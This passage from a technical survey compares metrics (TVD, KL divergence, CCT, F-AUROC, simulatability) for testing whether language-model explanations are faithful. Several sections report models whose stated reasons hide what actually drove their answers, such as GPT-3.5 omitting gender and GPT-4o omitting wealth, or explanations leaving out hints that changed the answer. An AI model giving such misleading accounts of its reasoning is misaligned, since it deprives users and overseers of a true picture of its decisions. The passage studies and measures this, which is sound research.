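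Bushnaq and colleagues used a different test, in which a language model has to spot the one text that doesn't activate a unit among several that do. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Their subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer when the team ignored importances below 0.1. Transcoders trained on the final output scored worse, which suggests that training on the output alone can make units harder to read. This is consistent with the interpretability result of Braun and colleagues, which was for the version that also matched later activations.

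A readable unit can also mislead the reader. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, where they could check every possible input, and found that some labels they had given units based on example texts were wrong. They had thought that one unit represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to a particular pair of final digits, 6 and 9. They also looked for a unit that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku write "during". They tested 12 prompts that the model completes with that word, and no unit was active on all of them, so anyone who labelled one of these units "say 'during'" would have expected it to be active on prompts where it was inactive.

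## Experiments that change the input

Testing a circuit or an autoencoder requires access to a model's internals. A researcher who can only send inputs and read outputs can instead change part of the input, measure how far the output distribution moves, and check whether the explanation included that part. Most of these tests measure the divergence between the model's outputs before and after the change, so when the divergence is large, a faithful explanation should include the changed part.

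### Erasing what an explanation highlights

Erasure tests suit explanations that highlight part of the input. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude" a 96% probability of being negative, and an explanation highlights "cold". The researcher runs the classifier on the highlighted part and on everything else:

| Input | Probability of negative | TVD from full review |
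|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 80% | 0.16 |
| "The soup was and the waiter was rude" | 93% | 0.03 |

A highlight is sufficient if it reproduces the output by itself, so the TVD in the top row should be small. It is comprehensive if removing it changes the output, so the TVD in the bottom row should be large. "Cold" is fairly sufficient but not comprehensive, because "rude" is enough to keep the review negative when "cold" is removed. Highlighting the whole review would pass both tests, so researchers have to account for the highlight's size.

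*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency formally: a good explanation method minimizes the total variation distance (TVD) between the distribution of labels given the full input and the distribution given the masked input, while keeping the average size of the highlighted part below a set limit. Researchers usually can't compute this TVD, according to the paper, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. The distribution given a masked input is an average over everything the hidden part could have been. If a photo shows only a beak, that means averaging over all photos that contain such a beak. Blacking out the rest of the photo and running the classifier instead gives the classifier's response to a beak on a black background.

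Many researchers use simpler scores based on accuracy:

Fid+ = accuracy on full inputs − accuracy with the highlighted part removed

Fid− = accuracy on full inputs − accuracy with only the highlighted part kept

A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. These scores change only when the top label changes, and they depend on the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using. Suppose a watermark makes a classifier mistake a dog for a wolf, and the explanation correctly highlights the watermark. Removing the watermark fixes the mistake, which raises accuracy and lowers Fid+ even though the explanation is correct.

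Graph neural networks classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules. One sufficiency score for them, in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.faithfulness*, uses the whole output distribution:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−D(P||Q))

P is the model's output distribution on the full graph, and Q is its output distribution on the part that the explanation keeps. The unfaithfulness score is 0 when P and Q match and approaches 1 as the KL divergence between them grows. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the total variation distance between P and Q is at most the square root of this score, so a score of 0.09 means the distance is at most 0.3.

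However, the code passes the two distributions to PyTorch in the order that computes reverse KL, which contradicts the formula in its documentation. If the model assigns two classes 50% each on the full graph and one of them 100% on the masked graph, the formula yields an unfaithfulness of 1, but the code returns 0.5.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Ordinary photos don't have black patches. If a classifier trained on them changes its output when a researcher blacks out the highlighted pixels, the cause may be the loss of important information or the strangeness of the image. Zheng and colleagues found that random highlights sometimes got better Fid scores than highlights that matched the known right answer.

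An earlier method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), retrains the classifier on images with the highlighted pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If an explanation method highlights birds precisely, the retrained classifier can learn to recognize bird-shaped holes. Its accuracy then stays high, which makes the highlighted pixels look unimportant. ROAR also requires training a new model for each explanation method being compared.

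F-Fidelity avoids both problems by making the training masks random:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of each input.
2. To compute Fid+, remove a random selection of the highlighted elements instead of all of them. To compute Fid−, do the same with the elements that aren't highlighted.
3. Never remove more than the fraction β of the whole input, so that the test inputs resemble the ones used for fine-tuning.

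Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, β is 10%, and the explanation highlights 300 pixels. A researcher who planned to remove half of those pixels (150) would have to stop at 100.

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues degraded working explanation methods with increasing amounts of random noise, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier scores did on images, time series and text. But the fine-tuned copy isn't the model that the explanations describe. Training on inputs with gaps might make the copy rely on more of the input than the original does, and the score would then partly reflect the copy's behavior. F-Fidelity also still measures explanation quality by counting correct top labels, even though it defines a good explanation in terms of TVD.

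Deleting the beginning of a text leaves an input that resembles training data, because developers usually train language models on fixed-length chunks that can begin anywhere in a document. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, therefore delete text only from the beginning. They compute the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with the full context and with a shortened one, then lengthen the shortened context one token at a time. Each token's importance is the drop in divergence when it is added. In a passage where an owl swoops into a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds", the words "owl" and "swoop" made a large difference to the prediction of "birds".

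One method uses KL divergence rather than the loss on the actual next token because the loss ignores all the other plausible continuations. The divergences are themselves the explanation, so there is no separate explanation to test. The scores depend on the order in which tokens are added, so a word scores low if the text after it already conveys the same information.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

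Erasure is harder to apply to written explanations because they don't divide the input into highlighted and unhighlighted parts. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Pepa Atanasova and colleagues instead look for words that change the model's answer when inserted into the input, then check whether its new explanation includes any of them. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something known to have affected the answer.

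Siegel and colleagues, whose 2024 paper criticized this yes-or-no test for considering only the top label, also found an easy way to cheat. An explanation that repeats the entire input will always contain the inserted word. Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), works as follows:

1. Run the model on an example and record its probability for each label.
2. Insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and run the model again.
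3. Compute the TVD between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Record a 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and a 0 if it doesn't.
5. Repeat for many insertions, and compute the correlation between the TVDs and the ones and zeros.

In one example, the model reads that three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses. It has to decide whether this implies that the horses are scrawny (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Siegel and colleagues changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", with this effect on Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta:

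| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1% | 75.0% | 23.6% |
| After | 0.1% | 4.9% | 94.4% |

The TVD is 0.70. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", includes the inserted word, so this insertion raises the correlation.

With two labels, a move from 49% to 51% has a TVD of only 0.02 but counts as an effect under the older yes-or-no test, while a move from 1% to 49% has a TVD of 0.48 and does not count. Two published examples show a similar mismatch. Adding "grey" to a sentence about cars lowered the probability of the original answer from 91.3% to 49.6%, just enough to change the top label. Adding "halal" to a question about where to find a business restaurant lowered the probability of the top answer from 84.6% to 41.9%, but that answer stayed on top. The TVDs are 0.42 and 0.43, but only "grey" would count as having an effect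 under the yes-or-no test.

Because mentions are either 0 or 1, the correlation has a simple form:

CCT = (average TVD of mentioned words − average TVD of unmentioned words) / standard deviation of TVD × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned)

Suppose explanations mention half of the inserted words. The average TVD is 0.30 for those words and 0.10 for the rest, and the standard deviation overall is 0.25. The CCT is then 0.2/0.25 × 0.5, or 0.4. Explanations that copy the input can't score well, because they leave no unmentioned words to compare.

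Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on three datasets. e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences like the one about horses, ECQA contains common-sense questions with five options, and ComVE asks which of two sentences defies common sense. Each prompt began with 20 solved examples that included human explanations. These are the results for the 70B model when it answered before explaining:

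| Dataset | Answer-changing words left out of explanations | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the yes-or-no test and worst on the CCT. Its explanations tend to go through all five options and repeat much of the question each time, so they include most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect. A word's presence in one of these explanations is therefore almost no evidence that it influenced the model.

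### Why TVD instead of KL divergence

Siegel and colleagues chose TVD because it is symmetric and because it gives less weight than KL divergence to shifts between very small probabilities, which are unlikely to affect the model's choice of label. In the tablets example, the drop in "alcohol" from 1% to 0.001% had little effect on TVD. This insensitivity is a drawback when judging a forecast, but it suits a test of whether a word influenced the answer.

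With Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of TVD, the 70B model answering first scored 0.412 on e-SNLI, 0.085 on ECQA and 0.129 on ComVE. Only the ComVE score changed noticeably. Spearman's correlation, which uses ranks instead of the TVDs themselves, gave 0.329, 0.068 and 0.046. e-SNLI still scored far higher than the other two, but ECQA now scored above ComVE.

These checks don't establish how KL divergence would have performed. Unlike TVD and Jensen-Shannon divergence, KL divergence has no upper limit, and ordinary correlations are sensitive to extreme values. A few insertions that pushed a label's probability close to zero could have dominated the score.

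### Whether the probabilities are needed

Computing a TVD requires the probability of each label, which companies don't always reveal. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested a version called phi-CCT that doesn't need these probabilities. It replaces the TVD with a 1 if the top label changed and a 0 if it didn't, then correlates that value with whether the explanation contains the word.

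They ran both versions on 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Across combinations of model, dataset and prompt, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT. The original yes-or-no test accounted for only 9%, even though it uses the same information about top labels. Most of the improvement that *The Probabilities Also Matter* reported in 2024 therefore came from penalizing explanations for including unimportant words, and little came from using the probabilities.

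The 92% figure applies to scores averaged over thousands of insertions. In a single case, the probabilities can still matter a lot. For example, phi-CCT would treat the "halal" insertion as having no effect. Phi-CCT may also have done well because most random insertions barely moved the probabilities, and models that explained before answering were so confident that moderate shifts were rare. On inputs where models are often undecided, replacing the TVD with a 0 or 1 would lose more information.

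The 2025 paper also found that both correlations favour short explanations when few insertions matter. Let TPR be the share of answer-changing words that explanations include, FPR the share of other inserted words that they include, and k the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then

phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √((k TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR))

The table applies this formula to two imaginary models, one of which writes long explanations and the other short ones:

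| Explanations | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT if half of insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 30% | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Short | 50% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. The 1.4% figure is realistic because that share of ComVE insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the models tested. When almost no insertions change the answer, even a modest FPR means that most of the inserted words mentioned in explanations had no effect on it.

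Siegel and colleagues propose a score called F-AUROC to remove this dependence. They ask the model for explanations of five kinds, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plot TPR against FPR for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information to 1 for perfect ones. It doesn't depend on k and, like phi-CCT, doesn't need probabilities.

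Larger models in each family scored higher on F-AUROC, and all the scores rose with accuracy on the tasks. This could mean that capable models describe their reasoning better, but the researchers point out another possible explanation. On common-sense questions, the reason that sounds most plausible to people may also be the one that leads to the right answer, so a model trained to write plausible explanations would appear faithful without describing its own reasoning. They don't expect this overlap in the cases that matter most for safety, where people would disapprove of a model's actual reasons.

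### Changing a concept instead of a word

Random adjectives can make odd sentences, and the factors people worry about, such as a job applicant's gender, are rarely expressed in a single word. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change whole concepts instead of single words. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

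Their method, causal concept faithfulness, gives each concept two scores. Its causal effect is

average of D(P_edited||P_original) over the edited versions of the question

where both distributions cover the possible answers. The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. Faithfulness for a question is the correlation between these scores across its concepts. In the nursing example, the swap has a KL divergence of 0.42 nats (and a TVD of 0.44), while the explanation-implied effect of gender is zero.

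Another language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, writes the edited versions and judges which concepts the explanations cite as influences on the answer. Matton and colleagues didn't have access to the tested models' probabilities, so they sampled 50 answers to each version. KL divergences estimated from 50 answers are noisy, so they fitted a statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender matters in one question about applicants, for example, it probably matters in others.

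They used 30 questions designed to provoke social bias, from a benchmark called BBQ, and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Social bias (90% interval) | Medicine (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score on both, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. The effects of individual concepts are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to answer who is generally incompetent, with "undetermined" as an option.

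| Concept | GPT-3.5 effect | GPT-3.5 credited | GPT-4o effect | GPT-4o credited | Claude effect | Claude credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing as an influence on its answers, though it hardly affected them, and never cited the men's wealth, which had the largest effect. Its faithfulness score on this question was −0.34. All three models almost always answered "undetermined" to the original question, and the GPT models explained that the situation was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The researchers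 infer that safety training had taught the models to avoid judging people by social group, and that the explanations hid this.

GPT-3.5 more often left the influence of social bias out of its explanations. In the bake-sale question, it was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich as when he was poor, but it never mentioned wealth as a reason. GPT-3.5 had the best score, but its omissions may be the more harmful kind.

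Claude's results on this question show a weakness of using correlation to measure faithfulness. None of the three concepts had much effect, yet Claude's explanations credited what the men were doing 55% of the time. Correlation doesn't depend on the absolute size of the effects, so differences too small to appear in the table contributed to a faithfulness of 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

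### Replacing KL with TVD in concept tests

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use the same method but measure causal effects by TVD. They say TVD is simpler and keeps effects between 0 and 1, the same range as the explanation-implied effects. A common range makes the two easier to plot together but isn't needed to correlate them, since multiplying all the effects by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

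A better reason to use TVD is that KL divergence depends heavily on probabilities too small to estimate from samples. Suppose a model answers "undetermined" 99% of the time and names one of the men 1% of the time. After an edit, it names him 60% of the time. The KL divergence is 2.09 nats. If it had originally named him 0.1% of the time, the divergence would be 3.47 nats, but the TVD would only rise from 0.59 to 0.60. With 50 samples, a researcher can't reliably tell 1% from 0.1%.

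Luo and colleagues calculate TVD directly from the counts of answers, without fitting a statistical model, and use 30 samples per version for the BBQ questions. Counting answers this way tends to exaggerate TVD. With 30 samples, an edit that makes no difference will still have an estimated TVD of about 0.1 on average if the model is evenly split between two answers. In questions where the model's answers are divided, concepts will therefore appear to have larger effects than they do.

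One study's main aim is to make a model's answers match its explanations. The researchers ask the model a question, delete from the question every concept that the model's explanation didn't credit, and ask again. In one experiment, they added hints to factual questions, such as a remark that the user likes a particular option. On questions where the hint had changed the answer, deleting the uncredited concepts raised faithfulness from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B.

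Much of this increase is built into the procedure. If an explanation doesn't mention the hint, the model never sees the hint before giving its final answer, so the hint can hardly affect it. The model's answers now depend less on things it left out, which may be more useful in practice than getting better at describing its reasons, which it hasn't done. On BBQ, faithfulness rose from 0.622 to 0.819 for Gemma but only from 0.780 to 0.786 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen credited different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the procedure also deleted different concepts each time.

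### What the correlations miss

The CCT and phi-CCT count an explanation as mentioning the inserted word only if it contains that word or another form of it. In the carriage example, an explanation that described the horses as cheerful would have counted as leaving out "joyous", while one that dismissed "joyous" as irrelevant would have counted as including it. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions by meaning, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Matton and colleagues use a language model for this and report that its judgments are good overall but sometimes wrong.

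The tests also do not measure how the explanation uses the word. "The carriage is joyous, so the horses are not scrawny" would score as well as the real explanation. An explanation with the wrong direction of effect would also score as well, because TVD and KL divergence measure how far the probabilities moved, but not which label became more likely.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) tests the reasoning more directly. It uses the explanation to rewrite one of the two sentences so that the explanation's logic implies a particular label, then compares that label with the model's output on the rewritten pair. Here a small distance is good because it means the prediction was close to the actual output. The distance can be a mismatch in top labels, a KL divergence, or a Wasserstein distance that penalizes confusing entailment with contradiction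 most. Automatic rewriting is difficult, though, and simple substitution can turn a sentence about a boy on a tire swing into "the boy is a tire swing".

Changing one thing at a time also hides interactions. In the restaurant review, either "cold" or "rude" alone is enough for the classifier to predict a negative label, so removing just one has little effect. An explanation that credits both words is correct, but these tests would rate both as unimportant. The CCT has the same problem when the input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer and the inserted word provides another.

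The opposite error occurs when concepts are linked. Luo and colleagues note that deleting one concept can change the meaning of what remains, so the measured effect of the deleted concept may include part of another's. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once. That would detect redundant reasons, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A question with 10 concepts has 45 pairs and more than 1,000 subsets, each of which would need its own edited question and sampled answers.

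## Surrogate models and readers that predict the output from an explanation

The tests that change the input check whether an explanation mentions the right influences, but most of them don't use the explanation to predict the model's output. A more literal test gets the predicted probabilities from the explanation itself. A surrogate is a simple model, so it can compute them directly, but a written explanation needs a human or machine to read it and predict them.

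### Fitting a surrogate by KL divergence

KL-LIME explains one prediction at a time. *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback-Leibler Projections*, the 2018 paper that presents the method, demonstrates it on a neural network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. Explaining the network's output for one image takes four steps:

1. Make 1,000 variants of the image by blanking out random pixels.
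2. Run the network on each variant and record its output distribution, P.
3. Set up a logistic regression as the surrogate. It has a weight for each pixel, adds up the weights of the pixels that are present, and converts the total into a probability. Its output is Q.
4. Choose the weights that minimize the average of D(P||Q) over the variants plus a penalty on the size of the weights.

The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer pixels in the explanation. KL-LIME extends LIME, which minimizes the squared difference between the two models' outputs. KL-LIME minimizes KL divergence instead, and the same procedure also works for models that predict counts or continuous quantities.

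To turn the KL divergence left over after fitting into a fidelity score, the paper uses a ratio called relative explanatory power:

relative explanatory power = 1 − (KL of the surrogate / KL of a null model)

The null model could give every variant the same probabilities, regardless of its pixels. If its average KL divergence is 0.40 nats and the surrogate's is 0.06, the relative explanatory power is 0.85. Khadka's score for circuits has the same form, with an empty circuit as the null model.

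Plotting this ratio against the number of pixels in the explanation shows how much fidelity each extra pixel adds. For an 8 that the network had mistaken for a 3, the curve levelled off at about 0.85, so no surrogate of this type could remove the last 15% of the null model's divergence. A logistic regression adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a pixel that matters only when another is present, and the remaining 15% may come partly from such combinations. In the explanation shown in the paper, which reaches 0.80, the left side of the 8's upper loop counts towards an 8, as one would expect, but the right side of the digit counts towards a 3.

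Like Khadka's score, the ratio depends on the chosen inputs. If the variants were all very close to the original image, even a null model would predict the network's output well, and the same surrogate could have lower relative explanatory power despite a smaller KL divergence.

### Counterfactual simulatability

A paragraph of English has no weights, so someone has to read it and work out what it implies. Showing the predictor a question along with the model's explanation of its answer would make the task too easy, because the explanation often gives the answer away. Counterfactual simulatability therefore tests the predictor on a different question:

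1. The explained model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researcher chooses a related question, called the counterfactual.
3. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the counterfactual, and predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual.
4. The predictor repeats the prediction with the explanation added.
5. The explained model answers the counterfactual, and the researcher scores both predictions.

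The difference in accuracy between steps 3 and 4 is the simulatability gain. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 0.33, because the explanations removed a third of the errors. Perfect prediction scores 1, and explanations that make the predictions worse score below 0.

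Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets of short descriptions of, for example, patients who may have heart disease or employees who may be about to leave their jobs. Each counterfactual was a real entry from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, using five models as predictors, some of which were among the 18. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%.

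Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men.

Scores can also be negative. Luo and colleagues added hints to factual questions and computed the normalized gain on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer. The gain was −0.190 for Gemma-4-12B and −0.083 for Qwen3.5-9B, though Qwen's 95% interval included zero. Explanations that don't mention the hint presumably lead the predictor to assume that the model ignores hints.

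The choice of counterfactual affects the score too. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. If the counterfactual is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor also needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation didn't need to include. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found that explanations helped both people and language models make predictions, but the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the counterfactuals. Predictors tended to repeat the model's original answer, and part of the benefit came from explanations making them less likely to do so, especially when that answer was wrong.

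### Explanations that accuracy can't separate

These studies score predictions as right or wrong, which ignores how confident the predictor should be. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a counterfactual 90% of the time. Without an explanation, a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 50%. Readers of three different explanations give it 80%, 99% and 90%.

| Predictor | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence | TVD | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
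|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 0.368 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Explanation A | 80% | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.362 | 0.100 |
| Explanation B | 99% | 0.144 | 0.09 | 0.470 | 0.098 |
| Explanation C | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.090 |

All three readers correctly identify the model's most likely answer, so each is right 90% of the time when the researcher compares that prediction with one sampled answer. A predictor who guesses at random without an explanation is right 50% of the time, so the normalized gain is 0.8 for all three explanations. Even C can't score 1, because nobody can predict a random answer every time. Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question, so any randomness in the models' answers would have lowered the models' scores and might account for some of the explanations that seemed to mislead every predictor.

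KL divergence and TVD both rank C first but rank A and B differently. KL divergence ranks B below A because B leads its reader to treat "no" as a one-in-100 event when it happens one time in 10, and KL divergence penalizes this more than A's error in the other direction. KL-LIME's relative explanatory power is 1 minus the ratio of each explanation's KL divergence to that of a null model. With the predictor that has no explanation as the null model, at 0.368 nats, the scores are 0.90 for A, 0.61 for B and 1 for C.

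### Scoring probabilities against sampled answers

If the researcher can see only sampled answers, log loss still ranks the readers by KL divergence, since it adds the same entropy (0.325 nats here) to every score. The Brier score is an alternative. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the model's probability of "yes" is p and the prediction is q, the expected score is

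(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the square of the TVD, and the second is the same for every predictor, so on a single yes-or-no question the Brier score ranks predictions in the same order as TVD. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so one overconfident prediction can't dominate an average the way it can with log loss.

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so a predictor gets the best expected score by giving the model's true probability. The absolute difference between the prediction and a sampled answer doesn't have this property. In the example, a prediction of 90% would have an expected difference of 0.18, while a prediction of 100% would have an expected difference of only 0.10. Computing TVD against one sampled answer per question would therefore reward overconfidence. TVD works when the researcher has the model's probabilities or a good estimate of them.

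Telling good explanations apart also takes many sampled answers. C's log loss is on average 0.037 nats lower than A's, but the difference varies so much between answers that the average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 175 answers.

### A benchmark that scores predicted probabilities

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tested explanations by asking a predictor to estimate the probability that the explained model would answer "yes" to a question. The questions describe invented situations on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. They computed the model's actual probability of "yes" from its token probabilities. The predictor, GPT-4, saw 10 similar questions with the model's probability of "yes" for each, and then gave a probability for a new question. In some conditions, each of the 10 examples came with an explanation. The new questions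 combined phrases in new ways and included some phrases that weren't in the examples, so interpolating between known answers wouldn't be enough.

These are the mean KL divergences for the two explained models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion):

| Source of the prediction | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the known probabilities | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression on the questions | 0.11 | 0.09 |
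| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, similar questions with different answers | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, the model's written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, words chosen by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No type of explanation reliably improved on the examples alone. The effects were sometimes larger on single topics, in both directions. Similar questions with different answers lowered the divergence from 0.19 to 0.15 for Flan-Alpaca on sycophancy, while Vicuna's written reasons raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on situational awareness.

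GPT-4 might have been unable to use even a good explanation, so Mills and colleagues repeated the test on an artificial model they had built, a simple formula with five variables. GPT-4's KL divergence was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered, and 0.16 with the formula's weights. GPT-4 could evidently use accurate information, so the results for Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna are evidence against those explanations, though real explanations may be harder to apply than a formula.

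Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions. Overall, no type of explanation clearly helped them either, and GPT-4 was more accurate than they were on almost every topic.

*ALMANACS* used small models from 2023, and current models may explain themselves better. The positive results from 2026 suggest that they do, but those results are accuracy scores on other questions, so they don't show that explanations now help predict probabilities.

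### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used counterfactual simulatability to compare two types of explanation that are usually tested differently. Three language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that couldn't be answered from the passage. Each of the 1,204 pairs consisted of an original question and a counterfactual question about the same passage. GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to the counterfactual question.

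Some explanations came from an attribution method, which changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth inserted the most influential sentence or token into a fixed phrase such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the attribution results as fluent prose. The models wrote the other explanations themselves, either as a short justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

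The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and token together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Attribution rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
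| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but the models' own explanations weren't always better than attributions. A justification written after the answer was much less useful than the most influential sentence inserted into a stock phrase. Fluency didn't help, since the prose versions gained only about two points. The average gain across the three models rose from 13.8 points with one sentence to 16.9 with three.

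Step-by-step reasoning may improve predictions partly by giving information about the passage rather than the model. To check, Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Each model's own reasoning helped most in predicting its answers, but another model's reasoning provided most of the same benefit. Crediting the full 24 points to knowledge of how Llama reaches its answers would therefore overstate what the explanation reveals about Llama.

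One of their examples shows how this can happen. The counterfactual question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and according to the model's reasoning, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini first predicted that the model would give a date. After it was shown the reasoning, which practically answers the counterfactual, it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

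### What the predictor already knows

A predictor can score well by answering the question itself and assuming that the explained model gives the same answer. To measure how much this happens, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Half of the test cases were ones that the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match the classifier only 50% of the time.

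Predictors given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no outputs or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. That score required them to match at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations did little for three of the four predictors and lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The clearest gains were on labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors' own knowledge was less useful. Explicitly telling the predictors to simulate the classifier usually lowered their scores.

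The content of the explanations often made no difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with terms like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another offered "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with either explanation. Poché and colleagues take these results as evidence that the predictors mostly solved the classification task directly, but caution that this doesn't prove the predictors didn't use the explanations. The predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones might behave differently.

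The basic control for prior knowledge is to run the same predictor without the explanation and report the difference. This works poorly if the predictor is already nearly perfect without the explanation, since there is little to improve. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the explained model gets wrong and choosing tasks that the predictor can't easily solve. Mills and colleagues chose questions without objective answers for a similar reason. If a model usually answers calculus questions correctly, a calculus textbook would help people predict its answers even though it doesn't describe the model.

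### How skilled the predictor is

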